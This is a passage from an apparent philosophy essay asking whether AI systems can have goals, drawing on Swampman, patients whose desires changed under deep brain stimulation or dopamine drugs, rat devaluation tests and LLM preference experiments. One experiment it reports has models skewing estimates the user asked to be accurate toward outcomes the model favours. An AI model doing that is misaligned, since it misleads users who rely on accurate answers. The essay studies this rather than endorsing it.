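Someone who shares Fodor's view of artifacts will say that the robot has no purposes of its own, however clever it becomes, because everything it does derives from what the sleeper wanted. Dennett replies that people are in the same position. The biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as survival machines for their genes. Genes can't decide what to do from moment to moment, any more than the sleeper can, and natural selection has in effect left that to brains. The argument runs:

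1. If the robot's purposes are only borrowed, that is because it exists to serve an end that it didn't choose.
2. Natural selection shaped human beings in a way that served the copying of genes, which is not an end that they chose either.
3. So either human purposes are only borrowed too, or this is no reason to say that the robot's are.

Dennett is content to call human purposes borrowed, and doesn't think that this makes them any less real.

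The obvious objection to the second step is that natural selection, unlike the sleeper, has no purposes to pass on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dennett sometimes wrote as if Mother Nature had intentions, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of explaining intentions by something non-mental. If nature's purposes are only metaphorical, then human purposes are the first real ones in the chain, and the robot's come later.

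According to a reader's comment on *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a mental state's being about something is *original* if no other mind caused it, and *intrinsic* if it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. By the same test, the woman's purposes are original and the robot's aren't. But the robot's can still be intrinsic, since after two centuries what it is trying to do doesn't depend on what anybody takes it to be doing. Being original also seems to matter less than it first appears, since a child whose parents had her so that someone would inherit the farm can still want to be a dentist.

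Dennett's argument therefore works well against the view that a machine can't have goals because somebody made it for a purpose. It doesn't show that goals need no history, because the robot and the woman both have a history.

### A mimic and a chance duplicate

Butlin's copycat, the system trained to match DQN's recorded moves, has the wrong kind of history. In the game with the crumb and the coin, the copycat would open the door, as DQN does. But if the record had shown DQN taking the crumb, the copycat would have learned to take it just as readily.

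Butlin doesn't count the mimic as an agent because the coin's value helps explain what the mimic does only by having influenced the training data. Butlin also considers a rival view, on which an action needs only the right immediate cause, such as reasoning in the moment. That view would avoid the need for a long history, but Butlin doubts it could distinguish DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning before it responds.

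Unlike Swampman, the mimic could soon exist, so anyone who thinks its goal is to get the coin has an objection that Butlin can't dismiss as resting on a merely imaginary case. Teleosemantics as such doesn't require Butlin's verdict either. Millikan's young sea otter also learns by copying, and she still gives a function to the state it acquires. Butlin's rule is narrower, and anyone who applies it to the mimic must also apply it to human behaviour that comes purely from imitation.

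A closer machine counterpart of Swampman would be a faulty disk that fills up with random digits that happen to match the weights of a trained language agent. For a network of just 1,000 weights, each stored in 8 bits, the chance of this is one in $2^{8000}$, or roughly one in $10^{2408}$, and real models are far larger. An ordinary copy of a model is different, because a company that installs the same weights on thousands of computers is copying something that training shaped. On Millikan's picture, copying is how functions get passed on, and the digits on the faulty disk weren't copied from anything.

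Suppose the collector finds this file, runs it and asks it to rank her timetables. It ranks them just as the trained agent would. The table shows how five rules about goals apply to these cases, assuming that the person and the trained agent meet whatever other conditions a goal requires, and that the agent learned from the long-term results of its actions.

| What a goal requires | Person | Swampman | Trained agent | Mimic | Chance duplicate of the agent |
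|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of some kind, including training | Yes | Not at first | Yes | Possibly | Not at first |
| Natural selection of the system's own ancestors | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Learning sensitive to later rewards | Yes | Not at first | Yes | No | Not at first |
| The right organisation now | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends how it works inside | Yes |
| The right organisation and consciousness, if machines lack consciousness | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

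Each row is consistent. A theorist who denies goals to both Swampman and the chance duplicate is applying the same rule to people and machines, even if the result seems odd. The rule doesn't always favour humans, since under the first and third rows a trained agent has a goal but an exact replica of a philosopher doesn't. A theorist who grants goals to Swampman but not to the duplicate can also be consistent, if the reason is a present difference between them, such as consciousness.

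Nothing selected Swampman's brain or the duplicate's weights. A critic who says that Swampman wants his tea, but that the duplicate can't be trying to rank the timetables because nothing selected its weights, is therefore applying a double standard.

It may be fair to treat the two cases differently later on. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* suggests that Swampman's brain would soon start improving his thoughts as he looked around, so a theory that counts learning as relevant history would not exclude him for long. A network with fixed weights can't acquire a history in that way. But the collector is using the duplicate, and anyone who thinks use gives an artifact functions can say that the duplicate acquired one as soon as she began using it.

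### What intuitions can establish

Philosophers who discuss Swampman mostly rely on their own reactions and those of their colleagues. If a survey found that nine out of ten people said he wanted tea, that would be good evidence that the everyday idea of desire doesn't include a selection history, which is also what most philosophical definitions of desire suggest. A critic of machine goals could not then claim to be applying only what everyone means by "want". But the survey wouldn't refute the constitutive claim, just as a survey in 1700 couldn't have refuted chemistry. Papineau similarly argues that imaginary cases can show which role people associate with a word, but not what fills that role.

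Others give such cases more credit. *What really lives in the swamp?* argues, against Millikan among others, that even outlandish thought experiments can tell us about scientific kinds if we treat them as illustrations of how scientists reason, not as examples of the kinds themselves. Swampman would then help us ask whether psychologists ever need to appeal to history to explain why someone made tea. *In defense of proper functionalism* (Boyce and Moon 2016) draws on cognitive science to answer a Swampman objection to a different theory, about what makes a belief warranted.

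A survey could test for the double standard more directly by describing both Swampman and the chance duplicate, asking whether each had a goal, and then asking why. People who said that only Swampman had a goal might explain that he can feel thirst and the duplicate can't. Right or wrong, that reason doesn't depend on history. If they instead said that nobody had trained the duplicate to want anything, they would be requiring a history of the duplicate that they hadn't required of Swampman.

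## Case reports of human desires caused by drugs and brain stimulation

Papineau could set Swampman aside because nobody like him exists, but doctors have treated real people whose new desires seem to have come from brain stimulation or a drug. Unlike Swampman, these patients have evolved brains and had ordinary childhoods. But nothing selected them for wanting the new thing, and their brains weren't working in the usual way when they came to want it. That makes them harder cases for a historical theory than the timetable collector.

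### A sudden taste for Johnny Cash

Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014), in *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation*, describe "Mr. B.", a 59-year-old man who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. He feared uncertainty, hoarded things and kept seeking reassurance, and neither drugs nor therapy had helped enough. In December 2006 surgeons implanted electrodes for deep brain stimulation, which sends electrical pulses into the surrounding tissue, in his nucleus accumbens, a region central to processing reward. Within six months his score on a standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild).

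About half a year after the operation, Mr. B. happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. Music had never mattered much to him, and for decades he had liked the same Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and, above all, the Rolling Stones. Now he listened only to Cash and bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs. He preferred the performances from the 1970s and 1980s, when Cash's voice was fuller. When the stimulators ran out of power or switched off by accident, he ignored Cash without realising it and played his old favourites again.

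That last detail is uncertain, because *The 'Johnny Cash' compulsion*, a short abstract by Mantione about what appears to be the same patient, reports nearly the opposite. During a blinded phase of the trial, the researchers switched off the stimulation without the patient's knowledge, and he went on listening only to Cash. Discover's *Brain Stimulation Makes Man A Johnny Cash Fan?* criticises the 2014 report for relying on an anecdote about flat batteries instead of a blinded test, and suggests that any successful treatment might have changed his outlook and, with it, his tastes. Mantione and colleagues consider a similar explanation. Mr. B. felt so confident after the operation that he called himself "Mr. B. II", and Cash's songs may have suited his new sense of himself.

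So the electrode may have changed his taste directly, or only indirectly, by making him well. Either way, he plainly wanted the records, and neither explanation involves selection for liking Johnny Cash.

Mantione and colleagues argue that he had not exchanged one compulsion for another, because he enjoyed the music, felt no anxiety before playing it and was not distressed when he could not listen. His case therefore differs from that of Quinn's imaginary man, who turns on radios without seeing any good in it.

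### Gambling on a Parkinson's drug

The evidence about drugs is much stronger, because it comes from thousands of patients. Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, which act on the brain's dopamine receptors. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (Weintraub and Mamikonyan, 2019) describes "Ms. A", a conscientious woman with no history of serious gambling, who took an agonist called pramipexole. Before taking it, she occasionally went to a casino with friends and limited herself to $40. After four to six months on the drug, she was going more often, staying longer and spending more. Over the next two years, as her neurologist raised the dose, she gambled away $1 million, some of it from the family business. She stayed home from work to gamble online, and when she couldn't get to a casino or a computer, she bought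 $100 worth of scratch cards.

Early on, she asked her neurologist whether the drug could be responsible, and the neurologist said it couldn't. When she stopped taking it, the urge faded within 10 to 14 days. A brief trial of another agonist, ropinirole, brought similar behaviour back.

A patient who starts gambling while taking a dopamine agonist might have done so without the drug. The DOMINION study, which Weintraub and colleagues published in 2010, addressed this by comparing patients who took agonists with patients who didn't. Its researchers interviewed 3,090 people in the United States and Canada who were taking medication for Parkinson's disease, and looked for four impulse control disorders: compulsive gambling, compulsive buying, compulsive sexual behaviour and binge eating. Weintraub and Mamikonyan report that 17.1% of those on an agonist had at least one of these disorders, compared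 with 6.9% of the others. Across the whole sample, 5.7% bought compulsively and 5.0% gambled compulsively.

DOMINION examined each patient only once, so it couldn't show who would develop a disorder later. It also found no relation between dose and risk. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol et al., 2018) followed 411 patients with yearly interviews for up to five years. It estimated how many of the 306 patients who began without a disorder would develop one within five years.

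| Study | What it measured | With an agonist | Without an agonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINION | Patients with a disorder when interviewed | 17.1% | 6.9% |
| Corvol and colleagues | Patients developing a disorder within five years | 51.5% | 12.4% |

In the second study, higher average doses and longer treatment were each associated with more disorders, and the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped the drug. Only 55 of the 411 patients had never taken an agonist, so the figure for that group is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8% to 30.0%. Patients were also not randomly assigned to the drugs. But Parkinson's disease alone is an unlikely explanation, because in two studies cited by Weintraub and Mamikonyan, newly diagnosed, untreated patients had no more of these symptoms than healthy people.

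People who take the same kind of drug for a different illness provide another check. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders in patients* with pituitary tumours combines studies covering 1,247 people. The odds of having a disorder were 2.39 times as high among those who took agonists as among those who did not. The increase was clear for compulsive sexual behaviour, but the estimates for gambling and shopping were too uncertain to establish one. The evidence for drug-induced gambling therefore still comes mainly from Parkinson's patients.

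### How doctors find out what a patient wants

Doctors who suspect one of these disorders often use a questionnaire called the QUIP-RS, which covers the past four weeks. *Deepening the decisional processes under value-based conditions* describes four topics it covers for each behaviour: how much patients think about it, how strongly they desire it, whether they can hold back, and what they have done to carry it out. The wording in *Validation of the Italian version of the Questionnaire for Impulsive-Compulsive Disorders* includes "urges or desires" that feel excessive or cause distress. None of the questions is about where a desire came from.

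The answers aren't always reliable, because patients may be embarrassed or may not connect their behaviour with a pill they take for a tremor. Staubo, Størset and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease*, gave the questionnaire separately to 42 patients on agonists and to someone close to each of them. On average the two sets of scores hardly differed, but individual pairs could disagree by about 19 points on a scale that runs to 112. Five patients scored high enough to suggest a disorder, and the person close to them agreed in only two cases.

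When reports conflict like this, a doctor needs more evidence about what the patient does. Ms. A's spending was good evidence, and so was her persistence. The scratch cards may be the most telling detail, since she found another way to gamble when the usual ones weren't available. (Psychologists have laboratory tests that separate a goal from a habit more cleanly.)

Doctors ask whether a drug is causing an urge because they need to know whether to change the drug. If the urge grows with the dose and fades when the patient stops taking the drug, the drug is probably the cause. But Ms. A's urge to gamble was just as real during the two years when her neurologist thought the drug was unrelated. Finding the cause changed her treatment, but it gave nobody a reason to say that she had never wanted to gamble.

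The same drugs can also cause punding, which Weintraub and Mamikonyan describe as repetitive behaviour without a purpose. A doctor has to distinguish a patient who is punding from one who is trying to win at slot machines by what each is thinking and doing now, because both may be taking the same drug. The doctor also can't tell from a record of how a desire arose whether the patient still has it. Ms. A's urge disappeared within a fortnight, although the history of how it arose hadn't changed.

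Doctors credit these patients with desires without asking about selection, even though they have good reason to think that a brain on pramipexole isn't working as it did when selection favoured it. They know that their patients have evolved brains, but that doesn't show that the brains are still working that way. A critic who won't credit a machine with a goal until someone shows that it has a suitable selection history is asking for evidence that doctors don't require even in these cases.

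### Whose desire it is

The origin of a desire does matter in deciding whether it is really the patient's own, or how much to blame the patient for acting on it. Ms. A took money from her family's business, and her relatives might reasonably judge her less harshly once they know about the pramipexole.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire authentic. On one approach, which *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* calls internalist, a desire is authentic if it passes some kind of scrutiny by the person who has it. In the best-known version, Harry Frankfurt's, the person must, roughly, want to be moved by the desire. Mr. B.'s love of Cash would probably pass, since he thought of himself as a new and improved man. Ms. A's urge would fail, because she knew it was ruining her and felt as if something had programmed her to gamble. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017),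 in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, look instead to a person's values over time, and treat whether those values are authentic as a separate question from whether a trait is authentic.

Sharp and Wasserman (2016), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Historicism, and Moral Responsibility*, think that a person's responsibility also depends on how she acquired her desires. They imagine Jane, who has devoted her life to fighting poverty until a surgeon secretly implants miserly desires in her, along with wholehearted approval of them. Jane passes Frankfurt's test, yet it seems wrong to hold her fully responsible for refusing to give. They explain this by proposing that a person is fully responsible for acting on a trait only if she wouldn't feel alienated from it after reflecting properly on how she got it.

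De Marco (2019), in *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life*, objects with a variation on the case. The surgeon also weakens the woman's dislike of having desires implanted, so that she would resent the operation but not feel alienated from the result. She meets Sharp and Wasserman's condition but still seems less than fully responsible. De Marco thinks this is because the desires bypassed her capacity to control her mental life. They would have bypassed it just as much if a strange electromagnetic field had produced them instead of a surgeon.

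This fits Ms. A fairly well. She agreed to take the drug, but her doctor assured her it had no such effect, so she never had the chance to agree to the risk. The comparison isn't exact, because her urge grew over months and she never came to approve of it.

Roskies (2015), in *Agency and intervention*, warns against treating something as a threat just because it is an intervention. Suppose damage to Harry's brain stops his decisions from reaching his muscles, and a neuroscientist uses a device to detect each decision and relay it to them. The device restores Harry's control over what he does. Roskies would therefore judge an intervention by its effects on a person's capacities, such as acting for reasons and holding back a response. But Roskies also suggests asking whether the person formed an intention in the normal way or the intervention simply caused it.

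All these accounts assume that the person has the desire. If Jane didn't want to keep her money, De Marco couldn't cite the origin of a miserly desire as a reason to hold her less responsible. The history that matters in these accounts is whether a person had any say in how her desires formed, not whether selection favoured them.

The distinction bears on Popa's view that an AI system's goals belong to its designers. The goals may belong to them in the sense that they should answer for what the system does. But Ms. A wanted to gamble even if her urge wasn't truly her own, so a machine that doesn't own a goal may still have it.

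### What the drug leaves in place

A teleosemanticist has a good reply to the clinical cases. Pramipexole acted on a motivational system that Ms. A already had, and that natural selection had presumably favoured because it got her ancestors to pursue things they needed. Her desire can therefore have a derived proper function, as the collector's does.

Research on the drugs gives this reply some support. Weintraub and Mamikonyan report that untreated Parkinson's patients learn normally from punishment but poorly from reward, and that agonists reverse the pattern. A patient on the drug may therefore learn a lot from a win and little from the losses before and after it. But a drug can't determine that the desire will be for slot machines, which Ms. A had encountered on evenings out with her friends. In DOMINION, the disorders were also more common in the United States than in Canada, which suggests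 that surroundings matter. The objects of desire still seem to come from what the patient encounters, while the drug changes how the evolved system responds to them.

It is unclear how far a system can depart from its normal working and still pass on a function. Roloff's account requires a mechanism to produce the new state in roughly the way that led to success in the past. If "roughly" covers a brain in which a drug has reversed the usual pattern of learning, it should also cover a trained language agent that forms a goal in response to an odd request. Otherwise, Ms. A's desire has no derived function, and a theory that requires desires to have one implies that she lost a million dollars without wanting to gamble. Garson and Papineau face this problem most directly, since they deny derived functions to the connections that nicotine strengthens.

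The cases also count against requiring goal-level history, at least if that means natural selection of the particular goal. A requirement that learning reinforced the goal is harder to refute with these patients, because feedback may have strengthened the desires of both Mr. B. and Ms. A. Mr. B. enjoyed one song before he looked for others, and Ms. A felt euphoric while gambling. Mantione and colleagues raise the possibility that the nucleus accumbens encodes a musical preference without any earlier experience of that kind of music. The retired teacher is a better counterexample, if she wants to see the bridges of Portugal before she has seen any of them.

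No case like these could show whether a desire requires a mechanism with a particular kind of history, because the drug or electrode always acts on a brain that evolved.

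## Laboratory tests for goals in animals, people and AI systems

Ms. A's scratch cards suggest that she was trying to win and not just repeating a routine. Psychologists can test for this difference in the laboratory by changing what an action produces, or how attractive the result is, and seeing whether the action changes too.

### Spoiling the food

A rat may press a lever because it wants the food that pressing produces, or out of habit, because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the movement. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes goal-directed actions as ones that an animal performs with the goal in memory, and habits as more automatic. According to the paper, long practice can turn an action into a habit. The rat's past rewards don't show which it is, because pressing earned food either way. To find out, experimenters use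 an outcome devaluation test, in which they make the food unattractive without involving the lever and then let the rat press again.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, did this with hungry rats in three steps.

1. The rats learned to press a lever for one food. They also received another food that didn't depend on pressing.
2. The experimenters gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food.
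3. Both groups could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced anything.

The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the control group. This happened in two experiments, one that gave the rats the two foods on separate days and one that alternated the foods within each session. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

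Each step rules out another explanation. The control rats had also learned to dislike a food, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. Withholding the food in the last step kept the rats from learning through its nasty taste that pressing was now a bad idea. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant.

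A later experiment shows that results can differ between two actions by the same animal. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Straight after the sugar session, eight rats received an injection that made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the others ($F(1,14) = 11.9$, where anything above about 4.6 would count as a reliable difference), but the groups didn't differ on the first action.

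In a follow-up, all the rats received the injection straight away, and half of them tasted the sugar again before the test. Those rats also cut back on the first action. Apparently a rat has to taste that the sugar has become unpleasant before it cuts back on the first action. Balleine and his colleagues concluded from the first result that different processes control the two actions, not that the rats had no interest in sugar.

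Some rats fail the test. *Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment in which injections put rats off their pellets, and they ate far fewer. But when pressing produced no food, they pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. They cut back only when pressing produced the pellets again. The researchers treat this pressing as a habit.

Habits like this are a problem for the view that the right history is enough for having a goal. Reward had strengthened the rats' pressing, which is the kind of selection history that an etiological theory requires. Animal researchers still deny that the pressing was goal-directed, because of how the rats behaved afterwards.

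Surprisingly, the simple learner that opened a door to reach a coin would appear to act from habit on the same test. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that neuroscientists associate habits with model-free learning, in which a system stores a value for each action but no record of what the action leads to. The door-opening learner works this way. After three games, its estimate for the door was 4.5. If its trainers then repeatedly placed it beside the coin and gave it no reward for taking the coin, its estimate for the coin would fall towards 0, but its estimate for the door would stay at 4.5 because it never opened the door during this retraining. Back in the corridor, it would still open the door instead of taking the crumb, which is worth 1.

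Butlin's rule counts such a system as an agent with a goal, but a devaluation test would class its door-opening as a habit. Butlin said that the account doesn't separate goal-directed behaviour from habit, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But they show that a historical test can be easier for a machine to pass than a behavioural one.

Passing a devaluation test doesn't prove that an animal plans ahead, either. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that an animal could instead store a summary of what usually follows each action and combine it with the current value of those outcomes. A learner that had stored "the door leads to the coin" would stop opening the door once the coin was worthless, without imagining the route step by step.

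### Telling people, and breaking the link

Experimenters can simply tell human volunteers that an outcome has lost its value. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes such an experiment by Gillan and colleagues on people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patients learned to give the rewarded responses as well as healthy volunteers did, but knew less about which outcome each response earned. After hearing that some outcomes were now worthless, the patients kept responding for them more often than the healthy volunteers did.

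Psychologists disagree about whether the patients act this way because their habits are too strong or because their control over goal-directed action is too weak. Neither explanation refers to how the patients came to have their desires. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in healthy people by training them far longer than the task required. They failed every time, and they take this as evidence for weak control.

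Contingency degradation leaves the food as attractive as ever and removes the reason to press for it. For example, a rat might have a 10% chance of a pellet in any second when it presses and no chance when it doesn't. The experimenter then starts delivering free pellets, so that the chance is 10% either way. Psychologists often express the link between action and outcome as a difference between two probabilities:

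$$\Delta P = P(\text{food} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{food} \mid \text{no press})$$

In this example, $\Delta P$ falls from 0.1 to 0. A rat that was pressing to get the pellets now has no reason to press, although food follows pressing as often as before. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes a related task in which the rewarded turn in a maze switches without warning. The rats' fixed routines break down, and they start to vary what they do.

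Researchers also run such tests on simulated learners. In a harsher version called omission, the learner is rewarded only if it doesn't press. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a case where pressing at first earned 1 point half the time and "leisure" earned a steady 0.1. For the next 750 trials, pressing earned nothing and leisure earned an average of 0.6. The researchers varied the first phase from 100 to 2,000 trials to see how longer training affected whether the learner stopped pressing.

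All these experiments include a training phase because the experimenters have to know what an animal has learned to expect before they can change it, not because a goal needs a certain past. In Adams and Dickinson's study, both groups had learned to press in the same way, and the experimenters judged them by how they responded once one food had become unpleasant. A chance replica of one of these rats, formed the night before the test, would also have pressed less for the spoiled food, and the experimenters would have counted its pressing as goal-directed.

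### What language models will work for

Nobody seems to have published a devaluation test on a language model, but Schulz and Scheuber explain how one might work. Researchers would train two identical copies of an agent by rewarding their responses, one briefly and the other extensively. They would then devalue an outcome, either by telling the copies that it no longer has value or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, and test both copies without feedback. If only the extensively trained copy kept responding, that would suggest it had formed a habit.

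Existing experiments instead check whether models work harder for the outcomes they pick when asked which they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94.4% of the rest.

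Each model then entered an imaginary competition. In one version, it had to write an essay in favour of more bike lanes, and if it won, a sponsor would save 60 giant pandas. In another, the task was the same but the prize was an outcome the model had ranked low. A panel of three other models, which couldn't see the prizes, chose the better piece. The researchers did the same with grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese, making 8,400 comparisons between pieces written for high-ranked and low-ranked prizes. They also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse.

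| Change to the prompt | Compared with | How often the changed version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prize the model ranked high | A prize it ranked low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| An appeal to make the greatest possible effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful prize, such as funding for bioweapons | No prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

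Essays written for the high-ranked prize won very nearly half the time, as they would if prizes made no difference. Bigger differences in ranking didn't raise that rate, and neither did letting the models reason before writing. The models wrote no better when the prize was saving 1,000 human lives than when there was no prize.

In a post about the study, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the researchers suggest assuming by default that these models have no desires. That goes further than the results, since a woman might sincerely prefer saving elephants to saving cockroaches and still write an equally good essay for a sponsor of either cause. When a reader asked how people would do on the same test, the reply was that a human comparison was beyond the project's scope and budget. Nobody will know whether people would do better than the models until someone runs that comparison.

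The experiment also concerns standing preferences, not goals that a model takes up from an instruction. A model told to write a compelling essay may be trying to do so even if the prospect of helping pandas doesn't improve its work. The harmful prizes, however, did change the quality of the work. The researchers chose prizes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. If the models do avoid contributing to harm, they can have this goal even though they learned it through training, just as a dog trained to stay off the sofa can want to stay off it. But the mention of bioweapons might also have lowered the quality of the writing even if the models had no such goal.

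Another reader suspected the models could tell the competition was fake. The researchers replied that the harmful prizes appeared in the same kind of prompt and still had an effect, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. They didn't test the most advanced models because of the cost.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested more advanced models and found clearer signs that preferences affect behaviour. In one exploratory experiment, they asked models to send a small amount of bitcoin to various recipients, using a tool that always failed. They counted how many times each model tried before giving up, and separately asked how much it liked the idea of a donation to each recipient. The correlation between liking and persistence was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect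 one. In 68% of runs where Gemini could choose the recipient, it was still trying when the experimenters stopped it after 300 turns.

In another experiment, the user asked for an accurate estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet. If the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, the user would donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the good side about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58% of the time. A model that ignored the bet would have scored 50%. The effect was about as strong when the only stake was whether the user and a friend had to run 200 metres naked, so the models weren't responding only to charity.

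Betley and colleagues may have found an effect where Zhou and Ackerman didn't partly because changing a number is much easier than writing a better essay. The two studies also used different models. Zhou and Ackerman report a similar split in work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences affected their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. The evidence so far is consistent with preferences influencing some kinds of behaviour and not others.

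### Four rooms of letters

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, borrowed a method from animal research in which an animal must give up one thing to get another. They first asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about. Each model then explored four virtual rooms containing letters to answer. One room had letters about the model's favourite topics, another had coding problems, a third had repetitive tasks, and the last had criticism and belittling remarks.

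Each model had ten sessions in each of three conditions. In the first, it could explore freely. In the second, the favourite room cost 20 coins to enter and the hostile room cost 2. In the third, entering the favourite room earned 2 coins and entering the hostile room earned 20. The table shows the average share of letters that each model read in its favourite room. A model with no preference would read about 25% there.

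| Model | Free exploration | Favourite room costs most | Hostile room pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42.0% | 36.4% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.7% | 27.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did what they had said they would like to do when it was free. Even when the hostile room paid ten times as much, Opus 4 read more letters in its favourite room than in any other. Sonnet 4 switched to the hostile room, and 3.7 Sonnet moved in and out of it repeatedly, collecting an average of 1,150 coins per session.

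The coins are hard to interpret because they bought nothing and the models had no stated reason to save them. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left. People also collect worthless points in games, so a model could chase coins and still care about the letters. But ten sessions per condition, some of which ended in repetitive loops, can't show much about how strong a model's preferences were.

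Tagliabue and Dung also gave models a 42-item questionnaire about wellbeing. The answers often changed when the researchers altered the format, for example by asking for a flower emoji after every word. Tagliabue and Dung are therefore unsure whether their methods measure welfare, though they think the agreement between what some models said and did is promising.

### A formula for goal-directedness

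Other researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness without guessing in advance what a system wants. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, begin with a policy, which is a rule specifying what to do in every situation. They compare two ways of generating one. Someone could pick a policy entirely at random, or could pick a random set of rewards and then find a policy that does well at earning them. The goal-directedness $G$ of a policy $\pi_0$ is then

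$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{chosen to suit random rewards})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{chosen at random})}$$

A score above 1 means that the policy looks more like an attempt to earn something than like a random set of choices.

A robot that can move between two rooms, a kitchen and a hall, shows how the formula works. Each minute it can stay where it is or move to the other room, so it has four possible policies. Suppose each room gives a random reward every minute, and the two rewards are never equal. The best policy is then to go to the room with the higher reward and stay there.

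| In the kitchen | In the hall | Chance if picked at random | Chance if picked to suit random rewards | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Go to the kitchen | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Go to the hall | Stay | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Stay | Stay | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the hall | Go to the kitchen | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that heads for one room and stays there scores 2. One that stays wherever it is, or keeps switching rooms, scores 0, because neither policy is ever the best way to earn anything.

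The formula includes two ways a policy could arise, but the score doesn't depend on how it did arise. The robot would get the same score whether an engineer had programmed it, training had shaped it, or a fault had produced the same choices. A marble on a sloping floor would also score 2 if it always rolled into the kitchen and stayed there, so a high score in such a simple setting isn't enough for something to have a goal.

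Larger settings are more demanding because few policies would do well by chance. Ten situations with four possible actions in each allow $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, policies. Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 environments of this size and trained a program to distinguish policies that suited some set of rewards from random ones. The policies it rated as more goal-directed tended to contain fewer actions that left the system where it was.

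They also tried to extend the idea to a language model, LLaMA-2-7B. They trained versions of it on mathematics problems, giving some versions a correction for every word or part of a word and others only one correction per passage. A program could then use the versions' internal activity to tell them apart, even on different problems. This shows that training leaves detectable traces, but learning from fewer corrections is very different from having a goal.

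In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, the goal of reaching a marked square in a grid with walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the square every time.

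The researchers then removed the door but left the key, so fetching the key no longer helped. This comes close to a contingency test. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. The model mostly behaved as if it were trying to reach the square, but the key could still distract it. The researchers also decoded a map from the model's internal activity that showed roughly where the model and the marked square were, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map.

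### What AI researchers ask for beyond this

AI researchers sometimes demand more evidence of goals than animal researchers do. Adams and Dickinson couldn't test whether their rats' preferences stayed the same when a question was rephrased, or compare reported preferences with behaviour, because rats can't answer questions. Arghal and colleagues argue that researchers should examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour, because a model may fail at a task for lack of skill, or behave well only because doing so is useful. Animal researchers study internals too, and have found that disrupting part of a rat's striatum, a region deep in the brain, keeps its actions sensitive to devaluation. But they were willing to call a rat's lever pressing goal-directed on behavioural evidence alone.

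These extra demands mostly concern robustness, which is whether a result holds up when the wording, task or method of measurement changes. None of these researchers asks for proof that selection favoured the goal. Tagliabue and Dung mention evolution only to explain why they want several measures to agree. AI systems share neither the brain structure nor the evolutionary history of animals, so a test that works for animals may measure something else in a machine. This is a reasonable use of history as evidence. A model can also imitate what people have written about wanting things, which rats can't do.

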